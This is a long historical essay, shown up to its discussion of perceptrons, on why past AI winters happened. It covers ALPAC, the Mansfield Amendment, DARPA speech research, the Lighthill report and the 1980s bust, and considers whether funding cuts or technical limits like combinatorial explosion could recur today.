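# Why past AI winters happened, and which of their causes could recur now

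## What is an AI winter, and how many have there been?

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence, and interest in it, fall sharply across the field and stay low for years. The phrase became known in 1984, when a conference panel warned that the enthusiasm of the day might end in disaster. It echoes the "nuclear winter" that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Most histories count two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987, though they give different end dates for the second. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argued in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, December 2023) that the first never happened.

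Definitions differ too. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) defines a winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress. This treats a shortage of money and a shortage of ideas as one event, although research grants, commercial investment, public interest and the rate of technical progress can each fall while the others hold steady or rise.

US federal spending on AI research was still rising in 1988, a year after the later AI winter is usually said to have begun. It grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), though without one large military programme the total fell from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988. Public interest had already begun to decline. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found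 that, over thirty years of New York Times coverage, the share of articles discussing AI fell from 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. Over much the same years, the US government went from granting about 100 AI-related patents a year to more than 900, though the National Research Council attributes part of the increase to new rules on patenting algorithms.

A funding downturn is a fall in spending on AI, whether or not the technology keeps improving. A capability slowdown is slower improvement in what AI systems can do, whether or not spending falls. Neither is enough to make an AI winter, which requires a long drop in both funding and interest throughout the field.

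The timeline below draws mainly on the National Research Council's history and two further columns by Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* and *Between the Booms*, both published in Communications of the ACM in 2024. ARPA, later DARPA, is the US defence research agency that paid for much early American work on AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College, with a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, launches AI as a field |
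| 1962 | ARPA opens a computing office and begins to fund AI on a large scale |
| 1966 | A US government panel reports badly on machine translation, and American money for it dries up |
| 1969–73 | Congress ties defence research money to military needs; the Lighthill report criticises British AI |
| 1974–80 | Usual dates of the first AI winter |
| 1981–83 | Japan announces its Fifth Generation computing project, and the US responds with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large DARPA programme |
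| 1987 | Usual start of the second AI winter; DARPA abandons its self-driving land vehicle at the end of the year |
| About 1999 | Attendance at AI conferences reaches its lowest point |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a program trained on example images, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investors return |

Accounts differ on when the later winter ended. A common choice is 1993, but Haigh describes a slump lasting two decades. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs, rescaled each so that its peak scored +10 and its lowest point −10, and found that the charts showed 1995 to 2010 as winter. Because the rescaling gives every chart's lowest point the same depth, the combined curve indicates when winters happened but not how severe they were. The curve also reflects what people remember. None of the sixteen charts marks the Semantic Web, a plan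 to make web pages readable by reasoning programs, although it had a research boom between 2000 and 2010.

### Did the 1970s winter happen?

In the standard account, researchers promised too much, critics pointed this out, and governments stopped funding the research. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) lists the usual critics: James Lighthill, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* described the limits of early neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units). *A brief history of AI* (2021) attributes a winter that lasted until the 1980s to British and American cuts to university research.

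Haigh's 2023 column tests this against two counts. The first is membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew by roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The second count is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in the large body of English text covered by Google's Ngram Viewer. The phrase became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which histories of AI usually call a golden age.

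One reason the 1970s came to be called a winter is that the researchers most affected by funding cuts also gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs. They worked at the few places that had received big ARPA contracts, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Meanwhile AI was spreading to many more universities, which had no large ARPA contracts to lose. Haigh went further in a January 2026 interview with the podcast network TWiT. According to TWiT's AI-written summary, *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, he said that the panels of the mid-1980s did not mention any earlier winter, and that insiders applied the label to the 1970s only in the 1990s. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) does report that Minsky and another leading researcher, Roger Schank, spoke of a winter in the 1970s, but its source is Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI.

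Neither of Haigh's counts measures funding, and a field can gain members while its grants shrink. Computer science as a whole was also growing very fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year, as Haigh notes in the column on the 1980s boom. SIGART's growth may therefore show little more than AI keeping pace with computer science. The Ngram figures include hostile mentions, so a book attacking AI adds to the total just as a textbook does. Still, a collapse of interest across the field should have been visible in at least one of the two counts, and neither shows one.

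Some laboratories did lose money, or at least were meant to. The Lighthill report targeted Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, notes that other writers have considered the report a major cause of the slowdown in British research. In the United States, DARPA moved funds out of robotics, hurting the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the early mobile robot Shakey. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, keeps the two-winter account and repeats the roboticist Hans Moravec's recollection that DARPA felt duped by researchers and decided to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing".

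Moravec's memory is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's finding that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". DARPA did begin to require interim reports, tangible results and a military justification. If the Council is right, its finding weakens both Haigh's explanation and the standard one, because the three elite laboratories central to Haigh's account kept most of their money and mainly lost the freedom to spend it as they liked. However, the Council relied largely on published accounts and interviews with laboratory leaders, and made little use of the agencies' own records. A year-by-year series of grants for the 1970s would resolve the question, but the federal figures in the Council's study begin only in 1984.

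The evidence points more to a severe downturn in Britain and funding cuts at certain American laboratories than to a winter across the whole field. The cuts may still have had a delayed effect. *NLP Meets the World* summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that the drop in US government funding in the 1970s was one of three conditions that together produced the winter of the 1980s. But if Haigh is even mostly right, there has been only one clear AI winter, and one case is a poor basis for estimating how often winters happen.

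### The winter after the 1980s boom

These historians all agree that a winter followed the AI boom of the 1980s. Early in the decade, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists, and governments in the US, Japan and Europe put large sums into AI. The boom was over by the end of the decade. Haigh's account of the bust uses the same Ngram measure that was evidence against a winter in the 1970s. By 2010, English texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups, and corporate AI groups lost their standing or carried on under other names. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most. Conference attendance fell sharply from its 1986 peak and did not fully recover until the early 2010s,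 according to *Between the Booms*.

These measures all fell, but the low point came in 1995 in the New York Times, around 1999 at the conferences and some time after 2010 in the Ngram data. Relabelling explains part of the difference. Neural network researchers preferred to say "machine learning", partly because the winter had given "AI" a bad name, and software firms sold rule-based programs as "business logic". Counting the words "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerates the fall in the work itself. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers.

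Technical progress also continued, and some research from those years underlies the present boom. IBM's speech group had shown that a system could transcribe speech using statistics on word sequences, without a hand-written grammar, and by about 1992 such methods had entered the mainstream of language processing. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR put Bell Labs' neural networks for reading handwritten digits into its commercial check-reading machines. Haigh also points out that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. This is good evidence that the field had low prestige, but it doesn't show that researchers achieved little, since the 2011 award went to Judea Pearl for work on reasoning with probabilities that had culminated in a 1988 book.

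Publication counts are an even weaker test. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) fitted a smooth exponential curve to the yearly number of AI papers in the database of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, and found no dip for any winter. But scientific publishing as a whole was growing over those decades, so AI's share could have fallen even as its number of papers rose.

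South Korea is the best-documented exception to the later winter. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, describes a group of young computer scientists, most with American doctorates, who came home in 1985 and founded the country's first AI association. They had seen the effects of inflated expectations elsewhere and warned against them, starting with the first article of their newsletter. They chose to work on getting computers to read handwritten Korean, with funding from government and industry. In 1994 the country hosted an international conference on neural networks with 300 papers from twenty countries. Shin makes the same argument in a journal article, *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*.

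The evidence from Korea has limits. Shin's publication figures include anything with the keywords "brain" or "neuro", which must include some neuroscience and medicine, and *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, a 2016 survey, says that AI there "was not always flourishing". Still, the Korean case shows that a winter in the leading countries need not reach a place with its own funders and its own problem to solve. Haigh accepts this and adds that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project.

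### How today's AI works, and who pays for it

The present boom is based on neural networks, which get their abilities from training, whereas the expert systems of the 1980s followed rules that people wrote. A network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how much every parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly to reduce them. This produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely.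 Much of the improvement since AlexNet has come from scaling, which means using more data and more compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) with broadly unchanged methods. Developers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results of past training runs, and can use them to estimate how far a model's prediction error will fall if they increase compute, data or model size. This lets a company commit money to a larger model before building it.

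The money also comes from different people. During the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. In the 2023 lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh contrasts that mostly academic, government-funded field with today's, which is mostly commercial and depends on investors. The largest spenders are now the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the biggest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They pay for chips and buildings with profits from their other businesses and, increasingly, by borrowing. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors, sell access to their models, and spend much of the money from both on compute. Governments still fund university research and buy AI services, but no single agency could now freeze the field by changing its rules. Investors could if enough of them lost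 confidence at once, and AI shares did fall steeply in 2026. University researchers would probably lose funding too. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives AI booms, and that the busts that follow reduce research funding along with commercial investment.

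## Why did governments cut AI funding in the 1960s and 1970s, and could that recur?

Histories of AI attribute much of the field's early trouble to four government decisions. In 1966 a US committee dismissed machine translation, and in 1969 Congress tied defence research to military needs. In 1972 a British mathematician told Britain's main science funder that a central part of AI had failed, and in 1976 DARPA let its speech recognition programme end. Officials defended three of these decisions by pointing to poor results, but in 1969 Congress was changing the purpose of defence money, regardless of the quality of the research. Better results can protect a field when a funder is disappointed with its progress, but not when the funder's purpose has changed.

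### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

For about ten years, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded work on programs to translate Russian scientific papers into English. Worried about slow progress, they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in 1963. The Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it (Hutchins, 1996, *ALPAC*).

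ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted that an agency could fund machine translation research either because it was good science or because it would soon make translation better or cheaper. Most of the money had been given for the practical reason, so the report judged the work by that standard, starting with the demand for translation. The government's own translation service, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. No intelligence agency was asking for more money for human translators. All government translation cost only roughly $13 million a year, so even a perfect machine could not have saved more than that.

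The committee then compared the Air Force's machine translation system, whose output human editors corrected, with the alternatives.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation with human editing | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | Not given |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
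| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) | 50 pages in 15 days |

According to many later summaries, including one by Hutchins (2014), the committee found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation. That is true only of the comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service, and the real gap was somewhat smaller because the machine's cost was per Russian word and the service's was per English word. Russian has no articles, so a text usually has more words in English. Machine translation was slightly cheaper than translation by the Air Force's own staff, but its $36 cost left out overheads and equipment, while the contractors' price included their overheads. Human editing and the assembly of the final pages made up more than 70% of the cost of machine translation, so a faster computer would have saved very little.

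The committee judged translation quality mainly from an evaluation by one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, and concluded that uncorrected machine output was mostly decipherable but slow to read and sometimes wrong. It also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research, in which people read the same Russian documents in human and machine translation. In physics, readers of uncorrected machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing shrank those gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, editing barely helped comprehension, which stayed 23% lower than with human translation.

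Some of the committee's other evidence was weaker. It asked seven editors to rank ten translations, and those from the Joint Publications Research Service scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the five Air Force samples was an unedited draft by a human, and it came last. The committee also printed recent machine output beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and said the older ones read better. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems worked on ordinary text and two of them were still prototypes. But he agrees that the quality was poor and did not justify the money.

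The committee counted $19.8 million of government spending over the decade: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks the true figure for American research was closer to $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force money probably paid for computer equipment.

The committee wanted agencies to support the study of language by computer as a science and to fund modest tools for human translators, not to abandon the subject. Reviewers at the Academy worried that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop everything, so Pierce added a proposal for $2.5–3 million a year at four or five research centres, which was more than the government had been spending on average on machine translation. The proposal had little effect, and people became reluctant to admit an interest in machine translation. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine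 translation over fifty years*, judges that the report virtually ended American research on the subject for more than a decade, and elsewhere he puts the gap in substantial government funding at about twenty years.

Some of the decline came before the ALPAC report. Projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended, and Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised, had received no money since 1963. According to the committee's figures, Air Force spending fell from $2.0 million in 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965, the year before publication, although the 1964 total may include equipment for the system that entered service that February. The University of Texas continued its work until 1975. The evidence on costs and readability was strong enough to show that the programs had failed to save money, so ALPAC is the clearest case of a cut that followed from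 results. But the agencies made the savings the report supported and mostly ignored its recommendations that would have cost money.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, objected to universities depending on the armed forces, not to AI. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported in February 1970 on a speech in which he complained that the Defense Department planned to spend $311 million on the kind of basic research that universities do, compared with NSF's $277 million. He suggested cutting the military's academic funding to a quarter of NSF's by mid-1971, and did not think it would be a calamity if the total fell. Section 203 of the 1970 defence procurement act, known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the department from paying for any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or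 operation".

The armed services then reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434 of them. Congress's auditors at GAO checked this review in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*. Only 220 of the disqualified projects had money for 1970, and together they held $8.8 million, about 2% of that year's research funds. One was a fourteen-year study of tooth decay, which the Navy dropped because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. ARPA disqualified nothing. The auditors thought it had interpreted the law generously, and they questioned a $9.6 million ARPA project on computer tools for behavioural science that seemed to them to be NSF's responsibility. Ordinary budget cuts did more damage that year. A Pentagon official told Physics Today that the department already had to cut basic and applied research by 13–15%, and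 that section 203 would account for less than that.

These figures cast doubt on the common claim that the amendment cut AI funding. However, the auditors looked only at projects already under way in the law's first months, and its main effect was to make programme managers more cautious about what they requested afterwards. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the National Research Council's history, describes how Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate military use. GAO auditors pressed the same point in an evaluation of Air Force research on analysing language by computer, warning that money spent on work far from the service's mission left less for work close to it.

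Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of Stanford's AI projects, described in Aspray (1989), *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*, how ARPA began to demand results from AI research. In the 1960s, a proposal to the agency was little more than a handshake, and nobody minded if a researcher switched to a more interesting problem halfway through the year. Around 1970 or 1971, ARPA's director, Steve Lukasik, began asking what AI had done for him lately. Researchers spent months compiling an answer. By Feigenbaum's account, the most persuasive part was his own Dendral, a program that worked out molecular structures from chemical measurements about as well as specialists with doctorates. A later director, George Heilmeier, was harsh on AI, but Feigenbaum could recall no budget cuts, or only small ones.

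This is one man's memory after almost twenty years, and his work was the kind DARPA had come to want. The robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute fared much worse. But his account fits the Council's finding that the three big university laboratories kept most of their money. The amendment and the pressure that followed changed the terms of the funding far more than the amount, without anyone first deciding that AI had failed. The emphasis on military relevance later helped the field, because it was also the argument for the much larger sums DARPA spent in the 1980s under the Strategic Computing Initiative.

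### Speech Understanding Research

Roberts started this programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that would understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, among them the AI pioneer Allen Newell, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts planned to continue for five more. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Stanford Research Institute and two companies.

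The best system at the end of the programme was Carnegie Mellon's Harpy. Its designers combined every sentence that its grammar allowed into one large network of possible sounds. Harpy then searched for the path through the network that best matched a recording, dropping unlikely paths as it went. In a 1977 review, the speech scientist Dennis Klatt reported that Harpy understood 95% of the test sentences, from five speakers, against a target of 90%. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but its grammar was so restrictive that on average only about 33 of them could come next, which made the task much easier than the vocabulary size suggests.

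People disputed whether the results met the target, because DARPA and its contractors had not worked out the details of the tests at the start. Harpy came closest and may have exceeded the benchmarks, according to the National Research Council, but some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers believed that the programme had failed. Nobody tested the system that the Stanford Research Institute built with one of the companies. Roberts had left the agency in 1973, so the decision about a second phase fell to people who had not planned it, and they did not fund one.

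DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, but the statistical approach to it survived because others funded it. James and Janet Baker, two Carnegie Mellon students in the programme, had used this approach in a predecessor of Harpy that they wrote. They took it to IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 their company launched a general dictation program for ordinary continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

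The twenty-year wait is some evidence that the managers were right to end the programme. At IBM in the late 1970s, the Bakers' program needed about an hour of a large computer's time to decode one sentence, so soldiers could not have used it soon. Stopping was defensible if the aim was a working military system, but the researchers had a fair claim to have met the aim written down in 1971. DARPA seems to have accepted part of the criticism, because when it returned to the subject, its managers agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand and ran them every year.

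### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council paid for most university science in Britain. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh, which had one of the two main groups, was pressing for an expensive American computer. Brian Flowers, who chaired the Council, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and new to AI, to review the field. Most accounts date the commission to 1972, but Agar cites a September 1971 letter from Flowers to Lighthill. Lighthill later billed the Council for thirty-nine days' work.

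His survey appeared in 1973 with replies from British scientists, and Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, set out the argument in full. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered machines meant to take over particular human jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating or assembling products.
- Category B, "Building Robots", covered devices and programs that imitated human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving everyday problems, without doing a useful job. Lighthill also called it the "Bridge" between the others.
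- Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, which researchers could check against findings in biology and psychology.

Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had disappointed but were respectable, and that automation had more in common with engineering, and brain modelling with psychology, than they had with each other. The case for a single field called AI therefore depended on robot building, which he judged a failure. Programs in this category worked only when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. General methods failed because of the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the possibilities a program must search. The best recent counterexample was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a conversation about blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired it but expected its method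 to fail on any wider subject. He predicted that AI would split up over the next twenty-five years as its useful parts joined other disciplines.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that category B was basic research aimed at finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who had named the field and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, objected more sharply. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* said that Lighthill's three categories left out what should be AI's main scientific activity, the study of how information and problem solving are organised, whether in a person or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had also praised conventional automatic landing systems. McCarthy replied that these relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that a machine landing on an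 unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy conceded that the field had been only moderately successful, complained that researchers wrote papers about what their programs did without explaining how, and regretted the published predictions of colleagues who thought they had found a general method. His main objection still seems right. Lighthill's classification nearly settles the verdict in advance, because research that counts only when it helps two other subjects will usually look worse than those subjects do. But McCarthy did not say how a country with a small science budget should choose between AI and everything else, which was what the Council needed to know. Among the British scientists who replied in print, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill.

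Agar's archival research makes the Lighthill report look less neutral. He shows that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill early guidance on the direction of a report that appeared independent. He also traces its criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. The report's three categories were not new, since Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group that suffered most, had divided the field in almost the same way in 1964, into two main areas and a bridge between them.

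Lighthill may still have been right about the state of robotics, and he might have reached the same conclusions without guidance. But the Council picked an assessor whose preferences were well known and then gave him a direction, so his report is weak evidence that the results alone drove the decision. Local politics probably mattered too. One historian whom Agar cites describes resentment of Edinburgh's AI researchers, who attracted publicity and taught much less than other departments. Lighthill wrote in 1982 that his report had helped the university's AI work to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

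Lighthill's report gives no figure for the money at stake, because he attached no sums to his advice and removed his comments on individual British groups before publication. An introduction to the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and the Council that lasted almost a decade, though research continued. The next large effort came out of a review meeting in 1982. US officials also took notice. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which included some of AI's leading researchers and raised several of the same doubts about DARPA's programme.

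### One funder, one decision

The researchers who lost most in these episodes had one source of money and no other buyer for their work. Michie's group depended heavily on the Science Research Council, and the robot builders at the Stanford Research Institute had committed themselves to what DARPA wanted in the 1960s. Work survived where somebody else would pay for it. IBM continued its speech recognition research after 1976, and the German company Siemens revived the Texas translation project in 1978. Feigenbaum was unusually safe because the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, gave his group more over the years than ARPA did.

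A field is better protected from cuts when its funders decide separately and for different reasons. Having several funders doesn't help if they all take the same advice. Machine translation had three large sponsors, but they commissioned one committee and acted on its report. Advice can also influence funders in another country, as when American defence officials reconsidered robotics after reading a survey written for a British research council. A single dominant funder can also protect a field, as ARPA did for AI in 1970 when it declined to disqualify any of its projects.

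In 1966 the ALPAC committee asked whether machine translation was good enough and cheaper than hiring a person, and its negative answer affected nearly the whole field because the government was almost the only customer. Companies that buy AI systems now make the same judgment separately, so a bad verdict from one ends only one contract. Private investment is also much larger than government science budgets. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, while the National Science Foundation's whole budget, for every science, was about $9 billion. The comparison overstates industry's research spending, since most of the private money buys computing power, staff and products. Even so, no government committee could now set back AI as ALPAC set back machine translation.

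University research is still vulnerable to changes in government priorities. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants it had already awarded, many of them on diversity and education, saying they no longer matched its priorities. Courts ordered it to restore some of them. The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026. Like the Mansfield Amendment, these decisions were about mission and had little to do with bad results.

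The present threat is worse for universities in one respect. When Mansfield pushed basic research out of the defence budget, he pointed to NSF as the natural place for it, and the government asked Congress for more NSF money in 1971 to pick up good projects that the military had dropped. In 2025 NSF was itself the target, and no other agency was ready to take over its work. The White House did promise to maintain AI funding at key agencies while cutting most other subjects, much as ARPA had shielded its own projects in 1970. But AI researchers at universities also depend on graduate fellowships, shared computers and neighbouring departments such as mathematics and statistics, and the cuts would have shrunk those too.

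The groups most at risk today therefore look a lot like those that suffered in the 1970s: university laboratories without company backing, doctoral students, and researchers working on ideas that have no market yet. Government safety institutes are also vulnerable because they depend on public budgets. Countries where one research council pays for nearly all academic science are more exposed than the United States, which has several agencies and a Congress that can overrule the White House.

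A cut to these groups would not produce an AI winter, because companies would keep spending and models would keep improving. The harm would come later and be hard to measure. Carnegie Mellon's speech programme mattered most because its students left with a method that no product would use for another twenty years. A company that needs revenue this year has little reason to train people like that.

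## Did AI run into technical limits then, and could scaling run into them now?

Lighthill told Britain's science funders that general methods had failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and on that point he was largely right. The search programs of his day could not scale from small problems to large ones, however fast the computer, and Minsky and Papert had proved limits on the simple neural networks of the time. In modern AI, by contrast, each further fall in a model's error takes many times the compute of the previous one, so steady progress depends on rapid growth in chips, electricity and money, or on better methods. The supply of chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, but measured progress has sped up in 2026.

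### Combinatorial explosion

Most early AI programs worked by search. To reach a goal, such as winning a chess game or proving a theorem, the program listed every available action, then every action that could follow each of those, and so on until it found a sequence that reached the goal. If each step offers ten choices, ten steps give ten billion possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take about 2.8 hours to check them all, but with fifteen steps it would take about 32 years.

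| Steps | Possible sequences | Time at a million a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| 13 | 10^13 | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 10^15 | 32 years | 12 days |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years | 3,200 years |

A computer a thousand times faster therefore buys only three more steps.

AI researchers had known this from the beginning, as McCarthy protested in his review of Lighthill. They used heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring most of the possibilities. If a heuristic cuts the choices at each step from ten to three, fifteen steps give about 14 million sequences, and the slower computer finishes in 14 seconds. The work still grows exponentially, but by a factor of three per step instead of ten.

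Chess shows how much a program can reduce its search. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each side, means about 2.3 trillion sequences. A program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. This never changes the answer, and if the program happens to check the best moves first, it leaves only about three million sequences. McCarthy reported that choosing which lines to examine had turned out to matter more than judging the final positions accurately. He lost a £250 bet that a program would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second.

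Each heuristic worked for only one kind of problem. A rule for pruning chess moves doesn't help with proving theorems or planning a journey. Much later, programs got around this by learning their own heuristics. Go has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, far too many for Deep Blue's approach. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional in 2016, used neural networks trained on millions of positions to pick a few promising moves and estimate who was winning. Language models now do something similar for a much wider range of problems. A model working on a proof, for example, writes down a few likely next steps without searching through the rest. The combinatorial explosion still exists, but it no longer limits AI as it did in 1973.

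### Why SHRDLU's blocks did not become the world

Before researchers could learn heuristics from data, they made search manageable by shrinking the problem. Minsky's students at MIT built programs for "microworlds", artificial settings with few objects and possible actions. The best known was SHRDLU, the blocks program that Lighthill admired. Terry Winograd wrote it for a 1971 thesis. Users typed commands and questions, and SHRDLU typed answers and moved coloured blocks on a simulated table with an imaginary arm. It could answer whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it, explain its own earlier actions, and work out what a user meant by "it".

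SHRDLU depended on its world being tiny. Winograd wrote each verb as a small program that acted directly on the simulated table, so the meaning of "pick up" was a procedure for picking up a block. Counting only which block sits on which, five blocks can form 501 arrangements, ten can form about 59 million and fifteen about 66 trillion. A program that had to check every arrangement, at a million per second, would finish almost instantly with five blocks but take about two years with fifteen.

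Hand-written meanings also became harder to extend as the subject widened, because words affect each other. Two hundred words make about 20,000 pairs, and 20,000 words make about 200 million. Outside the blocks world, a program also needs everyday knowledge that nobody thinks to state, such as that people can't be in two places at once. According to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, insiders who wrote histories of the field agree that the need for such knowledge was the main lesson of the period, and that researchers moved from general reasoning to ways of storing knowledge. In 1974 Minsky proposed "frames", each of which described a type of object or event and its usual properties.

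Winograd later said that SHRDLU's famous dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably even on blocks. SHRDLU is therefore weaker evidence for either side. It did not show that a method could work in a small world and then fail in a large one, because it never fully worked in the small one. But the demonstration had persuaded a generation of researchers that a general solution was near. Haigh notes that for decades textbooks mostly described specialised systems, few of which anyone used beyond problems chosen to show them off.

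### The perceptrons controversy

Neural networks offered another route because they learned from examples. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it has a set of detectors that each output 1 or 0 depending on some of the points in an image. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. During training, a simple rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. Mathematicians proved that this rule always finds weights that work if any exist.

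In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert asked when such weights exist. They proved that a perceptron needs at least one detector that looks at every point in an image to tell whether the number of black points is odd. To tell whether a shape is in one piece, it needs detectors that look at more points as the image grows. A perceptron that solved either task on a small image therefore needed larger detectors to solve it on a large one, and for some tasks the weights also had to grow exponentially.

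In the smallest case, the machine has two inputs, a and b, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies a by a weight v and b by a weight w, and answers "yes" when the total exceeds a threshold t.

- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
- When only one input is 1, the answer must be "yes", so v and w are each greater than t.
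- When both are 1, the answer must be "no", so v + w is at most t.

But if v and w each exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. So no weights can meet all the requirements.

A network with a middle layer solves this easily. One unit can detect "at least one", another can detect "both", and the output can subtract the second from the first. Rosenblatt and others knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected adding layers to be unproductive, but they offered this as a judgement for others to test. Many later accounts presented that judgement as part of the proof.

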